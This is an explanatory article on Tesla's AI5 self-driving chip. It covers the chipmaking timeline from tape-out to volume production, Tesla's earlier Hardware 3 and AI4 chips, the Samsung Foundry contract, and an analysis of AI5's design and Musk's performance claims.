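# Tesla's AI5 chip and its tape-out at Samsung Foundry

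## What tape-out means and how a chip gets from design to volume production

AI5 is a processor that Tesla designed to run neural networks in its cars, robots and data centres. In July 2026 James Kim, a principal engineer at Samsung Foundry, wrote on LinkedIn that Samsung's version of AI5 had "reached tape-out" and that Samsung would make it on a 2nm process at its factory in Taylor, Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* and Nam's (2026) *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* both described mass production as close. Later that month Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on the company's results call that volume production would come in mid-2027, as 황 (2026) reported in *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감*. The ordinary steps of chipmaking are enough to account for the roughly one year between tape-out and that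 date.

### Designers, foundries and nodes

Two companies usually share the work on an advanced chip. One designs it, and the other, a foundry, manufactures its customers' designs in its own factory (a "fab"). Tesla designs AI5 and has hired two foundries, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung Foundry, a division of Samsung Electronics.

The foundry gives the designer a process design kit, a package of files that contains electrical models of the transistors and thousands of geometric rules that a layout must obey. The kit comes with a library of standard cells, which are ready-made layouts of small logic circuits that design software arranges in rows across the chip. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip-design software, notes that even a foundry's largest customers never see the recipe behind the kit, which includes details such as temperatures and etch chemistry. A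 layout drawn with one foundry's kit does not fit another's process, which is why there are two versions of AI5.

A node name such as "3nm" or "2nm" is a foundry's trade name for a generation of its manufacturing process. On current processes the number is not the measured size of any part of the transistor, although ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components industry, still explains it as transistor size. Within one foundry's range, a smaller number means a newer generation, normally with denser or more efficient circuits. The number is much less useful for comparing foundries. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* warns that rankings across manufacturers rest on the foundries' own metrics and on extrapolation, because nobody has measured identical test circuits on each process, so "2nm-class" is the safer term.

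### From logic to tape-out

Engineers first write the design as code in a hardware description language, specifying what every register and data path does on each clock cycle. Wong and colleagues estimate that in most large chips only 20 to 30 per cent of this code is new and the rest is licensed blocks, such as memory controllers. A separate team then looks for bugs. It simulates the design with millions of random but legal inputs, proves some properties mathematically, and loads the design onto emulators, on which programmers can start the operating system months before a chip exists. This verification can take up to 70 per cent of a project's effort. Once the tests have covered the planned cases and no serious bug remains open, the team freezes the logic. If a bug turns up later, the team has to fix the code and verify it again.

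In physical design, software converts the frozen code into a network of logic gates, chooses a standard cell for each gate, places the cells and wires them together through up to 19 layers of metal. The result is the layout of one die, the rectangle of silicon that becomes a single chip. The fab prints many dies side by side on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. A lithography machine can expose at most 26 by 33 mm at once, so a die can be no larger than 858 square mm, which is called the reticle limit. The usual problem in physical design is that signals arrive too late. At 5 GHz, a signal on the chip's slowest path has to arrive within one clock cycle, which lasts 0.2 nanoseconds. If moving or resizing cells does not fix a late path, the engineers go back and restructure the logic.

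The final checks, which engineers call signoff, cover several separate risks:

- Timing analysis tests every signal path at the extremes of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. For automotive parts the temperature range runs from −40 to 125 °C, against 0 to 105 °C for a typical consumer chip.
- The design rule check compares every shape in the layout with the foundry's limits on width, spacing and density.
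- The layout-versus-schematic check extracts the circuit from the finished drawing and compares it with the intended one, to catch stray shorts and breaks.
- Power analysis looks for places where the supply voltage sags or where the current would wear out a wire.

If the design fails any of these checks, it goes back to layout. Once it passes them all, the designer exports the geometry of every layer as a file and sends it to the foundry. This handover is called tape-out because the file used to be sent on magnetic tape. Some engineers instead use the term for the later release of the data for mask-making, after the foundry has run its own checks and added its own structures, so two accurate announcements about the same chip can give different tape-out dates.

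The stages before tape-out overlap so much that their separate durations mean little, but together they take years. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said that a company needs two to three years of preparation to make full use of an advanced process, and that the product takes another one to two years to ramp up once it is approved. Wei was explaining why a competitor could not catch up quickly, so he had reason to quote long figures. Still, the dates Wong and colleagues list for Intel's 18A process are consistent with his estimates. Early customers had a preliminary design kit in September 2022, Intel released the production version in July 2024, and its first processors on 18A went on sale in January 2026.

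### From tape-out to the first working chips

The foundry first turns the file into photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern of one chip layer. Light blurs and distorts such small shapes, so software alters the pattern on the mask to make it print correctly on the wafer. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for an AI chip, puts the time from first data preparation to production-ready masks at two to three months for a leading-edge process. Mask makers reported an average of 11 days for one mask at 7 to 11 nm in Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results*. A full set takes longer because it needs at least one mask for every patterned layer, and much of the computing comes before the first mask is made. A set costs tens of millions of dollars, so a layout fault found at this stage is already expensive.

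Wafer fabrication is the longest single step. The wafers pass through thousands of operations that deposit, pattern, etch and clean one layer after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites the US Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 figures of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Wong and colleagues give a similar three to four months. They also give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon, which is hard to reconcile with two months or more of mask-making unless the fab starts on the lower layers before the last masks are ready and gives the wafers priority. Foundries sell such priority as "hot lots", which saves several weeks. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, promises hot lots in 15 days, according to Bits&Chips' *Rapidus bets on ultra fast cycle time at 2nm*, but it plans to start mass production only in 2027. For a 2nm-class chip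 in an ordinary queue, 14 to 20 weeks is the better estimate.

After fabrication, the foundry probes the dies on the wafer. An assembly plant then cuts them apart, mounts the good ones in packages and tests them again. ECIA allows four to eight weeks for final assembly and test. A doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), attributes more than 75 per cent of a chip's total production time to wafer fabrication. If fabrication takes 14 to 20 weeks, that would leave at most five to seven weeks for everything else, which is roughly consistent with ECIA's figure.

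The first working packaged chips are engineering samples, made for testing and not for sale. Engineers power them up on special boards, run firmware prepared on emulators, and measure where the chips' behaviour differs from the design. Some first chips do not start at all. Many faults can be worked around in firmware, but the rest require a revised chip.

### Faults, qualification and yield

A corrected version of a chip is called a "stepping". The first silicon is labeled A0. A minor stepping, from A0 to A1, usually changes only the masks for some of the metal layers, and engineers can test the fix first by cutting and rejoining wires on an existing sample with a focused ion beam. For a major stepping, from A0 to B0, the team has to repeat verification and layout, and the foundry usually makes a complete new mask set. Most teams budget for at least one more stepping, and A0 rarely goes into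 production. Intel's much-delayed Sapphire Rapids processor reached E5.

In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14 per cent of chip projects reported success with their first silicon, and 75 per cent ran late. A vendor of design tools sponsored the survey and respondents graded themselves, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Even so, a perfect first chip would be unusual, which matters for any schedule that assumes one.

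Qualification is the set of tests a chip must pass before the customer accepts it for volume production. Wang distinguishes it from two activities that people often confuse with it. In bring-up, engineers find out whether the design works across voltages, temperatures and software. In production screening, machines check each chip for manufacturing defects. Reliability qualification adds long runs under heat and stress to show that chips of this design will last. Wong and colleagues report that the usual stress test runs for 72 to 168 hours, and for up to 1,000 hours (about six weeks) for chips used in cars and aircraft. If a chip fails, engineers may have to change its package, layout or manufacturing process and then restart the tests.

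Yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, determines whether production makes economic sense. The foundry charges for a wafer whether or not its dies work, and Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the price of an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000. The foundry raises yield by tracing defects and adjusting the process batch by batch. Each batch takes months to finish, so improvement is slow. Futurum Group estimates that foundries now need about a year after tape-out to reach commercial yield at advanced nodes, compared with three to six months at mature ones. Volume production begins when the fab steadily produces qualified chips in the quantities that products need.

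### How long it takes

The table adds up the steps for a chip that works the first time, with the production wafers starting only after qualification.

| Step | Short case (weeks) | Long case (weeks) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photomasks | 9 | 13 | *ZettaLith* |
| Wafer fabrication, first samples | 14 | 20 | Wang |
| Packaging and test | 4 | 8 | ECIA |
| Ordinary stress test | 1 | 1 | Wong and colleagues |
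| Wafer fabrication, production lots | 14 | 20 | Wang |
| Packaging and test | 4 | 8 | ECIA |
| **Total** | **46** | **70** | |
| **Total with a 1,000-hour automotive test** | **51** | **75** | |

These stages take 11 to 16 months in total for an ordinary chip and 12 to 17 for an automotive one. Each complete new mask set adds 27 to 41 weeks, because the chip has to go through mask-making, fabrication and packaging again. One such correction would bring the automotive total to between 18 and 27 months. These totals exclude the time engineers spend looking for faults. Hot lots save weeks, and a customer can also save time by ordering production wafers before testing ends, at the risk of having to scrap them. Wei's figure of one to two years and Futurum Group's figure of one year are broadly similar, though their start and end points differ slightly.

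Counting from early July 2026, Samsung's version would be ready for use in cars between about July and December 2027. Musk's "middle of 2027" is therefore at the early end of that range and leaves no time for a full correction. A robot or data-centre part that needs only the ordinary stress test could be ready about five weeks sooner.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

"Taped out" means that the designer has sent the chip's design file to the foundry. The foundry may not have made any chips from it yet, so outsiders have to rely on statements from the designer or the foundry. A named engineer's post is decent evidence, though weaker than a company announcement, and Kim deleted his after the press reported on it. A company can also complete tape-outs quickly without having a product. SemiWiki, a trade site, praised the Japanese chip designer Socionext for two tape-outs in seven months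 but still called high-yield mass production "the next big hurdle".

"Sampling" means that packaged chips exist and engineers are testing them. A photograph of a part with a legible date code is evidence that the chip exists, but showing that it works requires a demonstration or a measured result.

In trial production, the foundry runs small lots of the customer's wafers on the line it intends to use for volume production, to tune the process and raise the yield. Confirmation from the foundry or the customer that such lots are running would support the claim, ideally with the name of the fab and the process. A yield figure would be more informative, but foundries almost never publish one. All About Industries considers indirect signals more reliable, such as confirmed customer tape-outs, capacity commitments and wafer deliveries.

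"In production" has the loosest meaning of the four. According to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm wafer shipments pushed into*, TSMC started mass production on its 3nm process in the second half of 2022 but told investors to expect revenue only in the first quarter of 2023, because the wafers took that long to come out. The volume can also be small. Samsung described its first process with gate-all-around transistors, the type that 2nm-class chips use, as being in high-volume production for a couple of years, but SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* reports that the output consisted of one low-volume bitcoin-mining chip and a watch chip of under 20 square mm. Good evidence of volume production would be foundry revenue from shipped wafers, or the chip inside products that customers can buy in quantity.

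## 2019 to July 2025: Tesla's earlier chips and the first promises of AI5

Before AI5, Tesla had put two processors of its own design into production cars, and Samsung manufactured both. Their histories show roughly how long Tesla takes to get a finished design into cars on the road.

### Why Tesla began designing chips

In 2018 Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, ran on Nvidia's PX2 platform. Tesla had been working on a replacement since 2016, when, according to WikiChip, it saw no suitable chip on the market. Pete Bannon, the engineer who led the project, had come from Apple's chip team. At the outset he asked Musk whether he was willing to pay for a custom design. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) quotes Musk's reply as "Well, will we win?", to which Bannon said yes. Musk made the project public on a results call in August 2018 (Fortune, 2018).

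Musk wanted circuits that carried out the neural network's arithmetic directly. RenewEconomy quotes him as saying that a graphics processor (GPU) works in "some sort of emulation mode", a loose way of saying that it is a general-purpose machine running the network as software. He expected the new computer to process 2,000 camera frames a second, compared with 200 on the Nvidia hardware.

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2019, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues showed an example of a vision network in which 99.7 per cent of operations are multiply-accumulates, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. A chip built around that operation can devote most of its area and power to it. The team also optimised the design for a "batch size of one", meaning that it processes each image as it arrives. Many processors work more efficiently on groups of images, but waiting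 for a group to fill would delay a moving car's response too much.

The computer also had to fit behind the glovebox in cars that Tesla had already sold, use less than 100 watts, and cost little enough for Tesla to install two chips in every car in case one failed.

### Hardware 3

Tesla presented the result, Hardware 3, to investors in April 2019. The team took only 14 months to go from architecture to tape-out, and saved time by licensing proven blocks for most of the chip and designing only the neural-network accelerator from scratch. Samsung made the chip in Austin on its 14nm process, according to *Tesla Drives into Chip Design* (McLellan, 2019). A TechInsights teardown report, *Tesla UBQ01B0FSD Processor Samsung 14 nm FinFET Process Digital Floorplan Analysis*, independently identifies the same process. The die measures 260 square mm, less than a third of the reticle limit, and holds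 6 billion transistors.

Each accelerator contains a grid of 96 by 96 units, or 9,216, and each unit performs one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, which counts as two operations. At 2 GHz, one accelerator reaches about 36.8 trillion operations per second (TOPS). The computer has two chips with two accelerators each, for a total of 147 TOPS, slightly more than the 144 Tesla advertised.

McLellan argued that the useful figure is half of that, because the second chip is there for redundancy. Each chip has its own memory and power supply and runs its own operating system. In remarks reported by VentureBeat, Bannon said the two chips exchange driving plans and the car acts if the plans agree. In *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers*, Nvidia objected that Tesla had compared its two-chip computer with a single Nvidia Xavier chip, and had put Xavier at 21 TOPS when it delivered 30.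 Nvidia argued that the proper comparison was with its 320-TOPS Pegasus computer. Both objections to Tesla's counting are fair, but raw speed was only one of Tesla's criteria. The whole computer drew 72 watts, of which the neural accelerators took 15, and Bannon and colleagues put its cost at 80% of its predecessor's.

Musk said at the April 2019 event that Tesla had finished this design one and a half to two years earlier. McLellan reported that some cars had been shipping with the chip for a couple of months. Hardware 3 therefore took about 16 to 22 months to go from finished design to customers' cars.

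### AI4

At the same event, Musk said Tesla was about halfway through designing the next chip and that in two years its hardware would be "3 times better". The successor, which Tesla first called Hardware 4 and now calls AI4, began shipping in cars in February 2023, almost four years after the event.

The most detailed figures for AI4 come from outside analysts. Patel and Kostovic (2023), in *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, describe a chip very similar to the first one, with a third accelerator, a slightly faster clock and 20 processor cores instead of 12. Samsung makes it on a 7nm process, according to HotHardware's *Samsung Scores Massive $16.5 Billion AI Chip Deal With Elon Musk's Tesla*. Because the 7nm figure comes from a news report, it is less certain than the 14nm figure for Hardware 3.

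| | Hardware 3 | AI4 |
|---|---|---|
| First cars | Early 2019 | February 2023 |
| Manufacturer and process | Samsung, 14nm | Samsung, 7nm (press report) |
| Accelerators per chip | 2 at 2 GHz | 3 at 2.2 GHz |
| Computing rate per chip | 74 TOPS | 122 TOPS |
| Computing rate per two-chip computer | 147 TOPS | 243 TOPS |
| Memory type | LPDDR4 | GDDR6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 68 GB/s | 224 GB/s |
| Power of the computer | 72 W | 160 W (rating on the housing) |

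The computing rate rose by only about 65 per cent, while memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from external memory, rose 3.3-fold. Patel and Kostovic infer that Hardware 3 had trouble keeping its accelerators fully busy. If they are right, AI4 gained more in practice than its TOPS figure suggests, and Musk's "3 times better" is accurate for bandwidth, though not for computing rate. Musk later put the gain at three to eight times, "depending on how you count".

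Owners saw little of that gain at first. In June 2024, 16 months after the first deliveries, Musk said AI4 cars were still running Hardware 3 software in an emulation mode. He said Tesla would begin training separate networks for AI4 later that year.

Patel and Kostovic thought in 2023 that Tesla put too little computing power in its cars. They attributed this partly to cost and partly to what they called a "very stubborn belief" that self-driving did not need much. Nvidia was then planning a car chip, Thor, which Patel and Kostovic said would have more than 15 times the performance of AI4. Tesla's next chip was to be a much larger improvement.

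### June 2024: the first promise of AI5

Musk introduced AI5 at Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on 13 June 2024. According to Teslarati's *Tesla 2024 Annual Shareholder Meeting transcript*, he said, "We've just completed design on Hardware 5, which we're now calling AI 5". He said it would be ten times more capable than AI4 and compared it to Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip. He also said Tesla would put it in all of its cars and in Optimus, its humanoid robot, in about 18 months. Singh, in *Tesla Officially Announces FSD Hardware 5.0*, took that to mean around December 2025.

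Musk did not say what his "10 times" referred to. If he meant the computing rate, a two-chip AI5 computer would reach roughly 2,400 TOPS. Singh also gave a figure of up to 50 times for "inference power" (inference is running a trained network). That figure may compare AI5 with Hardware 3, since Musk said AI4 would probably perform about five times better than Hardware 3, and multiplying Musk's two ratios gives 50.

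He was more specific about power, saying AI5 would draw up to 700 or 800 watts in complicated traffic and much less in an empty car park. That peak is between four and five times the rating on AI4's housing, so a tenfold gain in performance would require a little more than twice as much work per watt. A newer manufacturing process and a better design could plausibly deliver that. The heat and battery drain would be harder to accommodate in a car, and harder still in a robot.

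Eighteen months was a reasonable estimate if the design was complete, since Hardware 3 had taken about that long. An automotive chip ordinarily takes 12 to 17 months to go from tape-out to volume production, so Tesla would have had to tape out AI5 in the second half of 2024 to meet that estimate. It announced no tape-out that year.

### July 2025: the design is finished again

On Tesla's results call of 23 July 2025, Musk said he hoped AI5 would be in volume production at the end of 2026. The two available transcripts give his wording as "by the end of next year" (Alpha Spread) and "around the end of next year" (MarketBeat, 2025). Either way, the target had slipped by about a year in the 13 months since the shareholder meeting. The promise had also become weaker, because in 2024 Musk had spoken of finished cars and robots, and chips reach cars some time after volume production begins.

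Musk remained confident about AI5's performance. He said the chip was so powerful that "we'll have to nerf it to some degree" for markets outside the United States, because it exceeded American export limits on advanced chips (Fortune, 2025). He gave no benchmark or specification that would let anyone check this. He also said there was still no other company's chip that Tesla would rather put in its cars.

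A few days later, Musk wrote on X that TSMC would make AI5, "which just finished design", as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung Foundry bags $16.5B contract with Tesla* (2025) reported. He had told shareholders almost the same thing in June 2024.

The likely explanations are that Tesla changed the design substantially after the first announcement or that Musk was referring to different milestones, and his statements do not settle which is correct. "Finished design" is not a standard term in chipmaking and could mean a settled architecture, frozen logic or a completed layout. It evidently did not mean tape-out on either occasion, because Tesla announced the first AI5 tape-out only in April 2026, 22 months after the first statement and about nine months after the second. To reach volume production by the end of 2026, Tesla would have needed a tape-out between about July and December 2025, and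 a first chip good enough to sell.

### Who was to make what

In mid-2025, Tesla planned to alternate between Samsung and TSMC. Samsung was making AI4, and TSMC was to make AI5, first in Taiwan and then in Arizona. Samsung would then make AI6 at its new factory in Taylor. Musk wrote on X that the Taylor factory would be dedicated to AI6 and that the strategic importance of this was hard to overstate, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and TSMC to Both Work on Tesla AI5 Chip*.

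Under this plan Tesla needed only one physical layout of AI5, drawn to TSMC's design rules. Musk changed the plan in October 2025, when he announced that Samsung and TSMC would both make the chip.

### The $16.5 billion contract

On 28 July 2025, Samsung disclosed the agreement behind its return. Its first regulatory filing did not name the customer. The Korea Times reported that Samsung cited a confidentiality agreement and referred only to "a global tech company". Musk then identified Tesla as the customer and AI6 as the chip. Samsung published an updated filing three days later, after Tesla agreed to be named.

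That update, Samsung's *Single Sale and Supply Contract* (2025), is the best evidence for the terms:

- The agreement is for "semiconductor contract manufacturing", and the counterparty is Tesla, Inc.
- Its value is 22,764,764,160,000 won, which Samsung converts to $16,544,160,000.
- The parties signed it on 26 July 2025. It took effect from 24 July, two days earlier, and runs until 31 December 2033.
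- Tesla makes no advance payment.
- The value and the period "may vary depending on operational circumstances", and Samsung warns investors that the contract could change or end early.

The won figure is exactly the dollar figure multiplied by the exchange rate Samsung used, 1,376 won to the dollar, so Tesla and Samsung probably agreed on the price in dollars.

The $16.5 billion order was the largest from a single client in the history of Samsung's chip division, according to *Samsung wins 23 trillion-won chip deal with Tesla* (Choi, 2025). Samsung's shares rose about 7 per cent on the news. The sum equals 7.6 per cent of Samsung's 2024 revenue, but it covers almost eight and a half years. Spread evenly, it comes to just under $2 billion a year, or about 0.9 per cent of that revenue. Futurum Group puts the price of an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000, so $16.5 billion would buy roughly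 550,000 to 830,000 wafers. This only indicates the scale, because Samsung's actual price is secret and may include other services.

The order mattered more to Samsung than its share of the company's revenue suggests. Samsung's foundry business had been losing billions of dollars, and it needed customers for the Taylor fab, which it expected to finish building in 2026. Nusca (2025), in *Samsung Electronics scores a major Tesla deal*, notes that a factory gains little from unused capacity. Nusca thought Tesla hoped to avoid American import tariffs by buying more parts made in the United States.

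The public terms commit Samsung to manufacture chips for Tesla and Tesla to buy them, but they omit most of the details that would show how firm those commitments are. Samsung is withholding the contract's name and key terms until the first business day after the end of 2033. It has not disclosed whether Tesla must buy a minimum quantity or pay a penalty for buying less. It also has not disclosed whether Tesla pays for each wafer or only for each working chip, which would determine who bears the cost of a poor yield. Tesla makes no advance payment under this contract, so it is not helping to pay for Samsung's equipment through a deposit.

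The filing also does not mention AI6, Taylor or a manufacturing process. Musk's posts linked the contract to AI6 and Taylor. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that Samsung would use its 2nm process, but the updated filing does not include that detail either. The wording is broad enough to cover any chip that Samsung makes for Tesla before 2034, so it is unclear from the filing whether Samsung's later work on AI5 falls under this contract or a separate one.

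## 2025: the design of AI5

AI5 is a system-on-chip, a single die that holds neural-network accelerators, general-purpose processor cores and the circuits that connect them to memory and other devices. Musk gave the fullest account of its design on Tesla's results call of 22 October 2025. In The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he mentions Tesla's own accelerators, Arm processor cores (the type that phones also use) and PCIe links to other hardware. Tesla kept the general plan of AI4. Its main changes were to remove two older blocks and add computing units and memory.

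The design was still in progress at the time of the October call. Musk said he had spent almost every weekend of the previous few months working on it with the chip team, although he had written in July that AI5's design had just finished. Tesla had also moved its chip designers onto fewer projects. In August 2025 the press reported that it had abandoned Dojo, its processor for training neural networks. Bannon, who had led Hardware 3 and then Dojo, retired that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor, accidentally thanks TSC*. Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's finance chief, said on the call that restructuring to combine the chip design efforts had raised the quarter's costs.

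### Where the specifications come from

Tesla has released few firm numbers for AI5. As of July 2026, it had not disclosed the chip's peak computing rate or the width of its memory interface, according to Tom's Hardware. The closest thing to a technical presentation is a set of roadmap slides, which Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding in 'Super Intelligence'* described in November 2026. The slides rename the chip SI5. 凤凰网's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, calls the slides "alleged" and notes that they wrongly list AI4 as using a 5nm-class process instead of a 7nm-class one. Tesla has sold AI4 since 2023, so this error is a reason to be cautious about the slides' other figures.

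| Specification | Reported figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Die size | About half a reticle, or 429 square mm | Musk, October 2025 call |
| Removed blocks | Graphics processor, image signal processor | Musk, October 2025 call |
| Manufacturing process | 3nm-class at TSMC, 2nm-class at Samsung | November 2026 slides |
| Memory packages | 12, from SK hynix | Photograph, April 2026 |
| Memory capacity | 72 GB | Musk, in an October 2026 press report |
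| Memory bandwidth | 768 to 1,536 GB/s | Press calculation from the photograph |
| Computing rate | 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS | Press reports that give no source |
| Power | 250 to 800 W | Press reports; Musk gave 700 to 800 W as the peak in 2024 |

### The blocks Tesla removed

AI4 has a graphics processor (GPU) beside its neural accelerators. A GPU contains many small arithmetic units that run the same program on different data. Engineers developed the GPU to draw images, but it can also do parallel calculations that a chip's more specialised circuits do not support. Musk said Tesla had removed the GPU from AI5 because AI5 "basically is a GPU", which presumably means that the new accelerators can do these calculations themselves.

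TeslaMagz, a Tesla news site, describes a design that would make this possible. It reports that AI5 has tensor cores, which multiply large blocks of numbers, and vector cores, which apply one operation to a whole list of numbers at once. The vector cores could do most of the leftover arithmetic. The description is plausible, but TeslaMagz does not say where it got the details and first illustrated its article with a picture of Hardware 3.

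The image signal processor turns raw camera data into a picture that looks natural to people. Most camera sensors record only one colour at each pixel, so the processor estimates the other two. It also reduces noise and adjusts brightness and contrast. A neural network does not need such a picture, because engineers can train it on the raw sensor values and it learns whatever corrections help it to drive. Raw values can even be better, because processing meant for human eyes may discard detail in very dark or very bright areas. If a car has to show or record video for people, software on the processor cores or a separate chip can do the conversion.

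A company such as Nvidia would find it hard to remove either block, because its customers use different cameras and write their own software. Musk made the same point on the call, comparing the connections between a chip's blocks to highways. He said that designers who do not know how much traffic each connection will carry have to make all of them large. Tesla knows which networks its chip will run, so it can size the connections accordingly.

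Musk said the deletions allowed AI5 to fit in half a reticle "with good margin" for the wiring between the memory and the other blocks. That implies that a version with both deleted blocks would have been larger than 429 square mm or would have had very tight wiring. Musk did not say how much area the deletions freed, and Tesla has not released a floorplan that would show it. Part of the saving would come from the connections that Tesla no longer needs.

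The drawback is a loss of flexibility. Tesla plans volume production for 2027, and the chip will then have to run networks that engineers have not designed yet. If those networks rely on an operation that AI5's accelerators handle badly, the chip would have to run it on its much slower general-purpose cores, because it has no graphics processor. Tesla can reduce this risk because it also writes the networks and can avoid such operations, though possibly with some loss of quality.

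### The die and the module

At about 429 square mm, AI5 would be 65 per cent larger than Hardware 3's die (260 square mm) and a little over half the size of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip (814 square mm). TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip* describes AI5 as half the reticle size of AI4, but Musk was comparing AI5 with the reticle limit, not with AI4.

Half a reticle is a useful size because a lithography machine can then print two dies in each exposure, if each fits within 26 by 16.5 mm. If the die were slightly too big, the machine could print only one at a time, wasting much of each exposure. A smaller die is also less likely to contain a manufacturing defect. Musk said "half" without giving a measurement, so exactly how AI5 compares with this limit is unknown. The TSMC and Samsung versions may also differ in size, since they use different cell libraries.

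The slides describe AI5 as a multi-chip module, with the processor die and its memory in one package. AI4 has a conventional package of its own. The AI5 sample that Musk showed in April 2026 has six memory packages on each side of the die. Tom's Hardware identifies the base they sit on as an organic substrate, a small circuit board made largely of resin. Shorter wires to the memory save energy and make high speeds easier to reach. Data-centre chips such as the H100 instead use stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are faster but cost more and need more complex packaging.

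### "40 times better"

Musk's best-known claim about the chip is that it will be 40 times better than AI4 "by some metrics". Tom's Hardware noted after the October call that the metric was unclear. Later in the same call, Musk said, "just to say safely, it's a 10x improvement".

His other statements explain some of the difference. According to 凤凰网, Musk gets to 40 by multiplying an eightfold increase in computing power by a fivefold gain from optimising the silicon. Mujtaba's *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out, Elon Musk Shares First Pictures* also gives eight times the raw computing power, along with nine times the memory. 凤凰网 treats the full 40 as an increase in computing power when it estimates that AI5 could reach 8,640 to 23,040 TOPS. By Musk's breakdown, only the factor of eight applies, which would lower the estimate to between 1,728 and 4,608 TOPS.

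Press reports usually put AI5's computing rate at 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS. TeslaMagz calls this roughly five times AI4's rate, which would put AI4 at 400 to 500 TOPS. But Patel and Kostovic put one AI4 chip at 122 TOPS and the two-chip computer at 243. By their figures, AI5 would be 16 to 20 times as fast as one AI4 chip and 8 to 10 times as fast as the pair.

Musk's recent statements point to a lower figure. TechRadar reports him saying that one AI5 has five times the useful computing power of two AI4 chips, or ten times that of one. *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tesla gave a figure of about ten times for a single chip on its third-quarter call in 2026, and that Musk has also said 12. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (December 2026) also reports him saying about ten times the raw computing power.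 Ten times AI4's 122 TOPS is 1,220 TOPS, about half the figure in the press.

**Number format.** A difference in number format could account for that factor of two. Neural networks can run on 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them per second. For example, 凤凰网 reports that Nvidia's newest data-centre chip, Rubin, is rated at 50,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and 17,500 with 8-bit numbers. TeslaMagz reports that AI5 can switch between formats. If the 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS refer to 4-bit numbers, the 8-bit rate could well be 1,000 to 1,250, or about 8 to 10 times AI4's. Alternatively, someone may have multiplied the rate of the two-chip AI4 computer by Musk's factor of eight or ten. Tesla has not stated a format, so neither explanation is certain, but Musk has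 most consistently repeated the figure of a tenfold gain per chip.

**Operations in hardware.** The fivefold "optimisation" in Musk's calculation probably concerns operations that AI4 performs inefficiently. Tesla built its first accelerator around the multiply-accumulate operations that dominated its vision networks in 2019. Many newer networks are transformers, which calculate how strongly each piece of the input should influence the others. They use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The chip calculates *e* to the power *x* for each score *x*, then divides each result by their sum. A grid of multiply-accumulate units cannot calculate exponentials or divide directly, so without dedicated circuits the chip has to approximate softmax in many small steps. Mujtaba reports that Tesla designed AI5 with transformers in mind.

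A large speedup in softmax would speed up the whole network much less. Suppose that AI4 takes 100 milliseconds to run a network and spends 25 of them on softmax, and that AI5 performs softmax 40 times faster and everything else 8 times faster. Softmax then takes 25 ÷ 40, or about 0.6 milliseconds, and the rest takes 75 ÷ 8, or about 9.4. The total is 10 milliseconds, so the whole network runs ten times faster.

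These inputs are invented, but the result is not very sensitive to them. If softmax took 5 per cent of AI4's time, AI5 would be 8.3 times faster overall, and if it took half, AI5 would be 13.3 times faster. A network would have to spend nearly all its time on the improved operation to run 40 times faster. "40 times by some metrics" and "10x safely" can therefore both be accurate, but the smaller number is a better guide to how a car or robot would perform.

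Other multiples have circulated, including "50x more performance" in the headline of The Driven's *Elon Musk says Tesla AI 5 chip design “almost done”*. That multiple may come from the comparison with Hardware 3 that Singh's 2024 figure seemed to imply.

### Memory capacity

Reports of AI5's memory range from 72 to 192 GB. Much of that range comes from guesswork and from changes of plan:

- TweakTown's *Tesla AI5 AI chip taped out in partnership with Samsung and TSMC* arrived at 192 GB by counting the 12 packages in the photograph and supposing that each held 16 GB of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory common in phones.
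- Mujtaba gives 144 GB, which is nine times the 16 GB that observers believe AI4 has.
- 凤凰网 gives 96 GB, because the November slides show six times AI4's memory. Faisal also gives about 96 GB.
- HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026), a Hungarian report from October 2026, says that Musk had cut the capacity to 72 GB of LPDDR5.

The last figure is the best available because it comes from a specific announcement by Musk. However, HardverFokusz.hu calls the change a cut of one third, which would mean an earlier capacity of 108 GB, and none of the other reports give that number. The slides came out a month later and still imply 96 GB if AI4 has 16 GB, so Tesla may have prepared them before the cut.

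Price is a likely reason for the reduction. *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Musk said the cost of AI4 had doubled because of higher memory and storage prices. Musk maintains that Optimus will perform just as well with less memory. Micron, a memory manufacturer, estimates that a robot needs 200 GB, although it would profit from selling that much.

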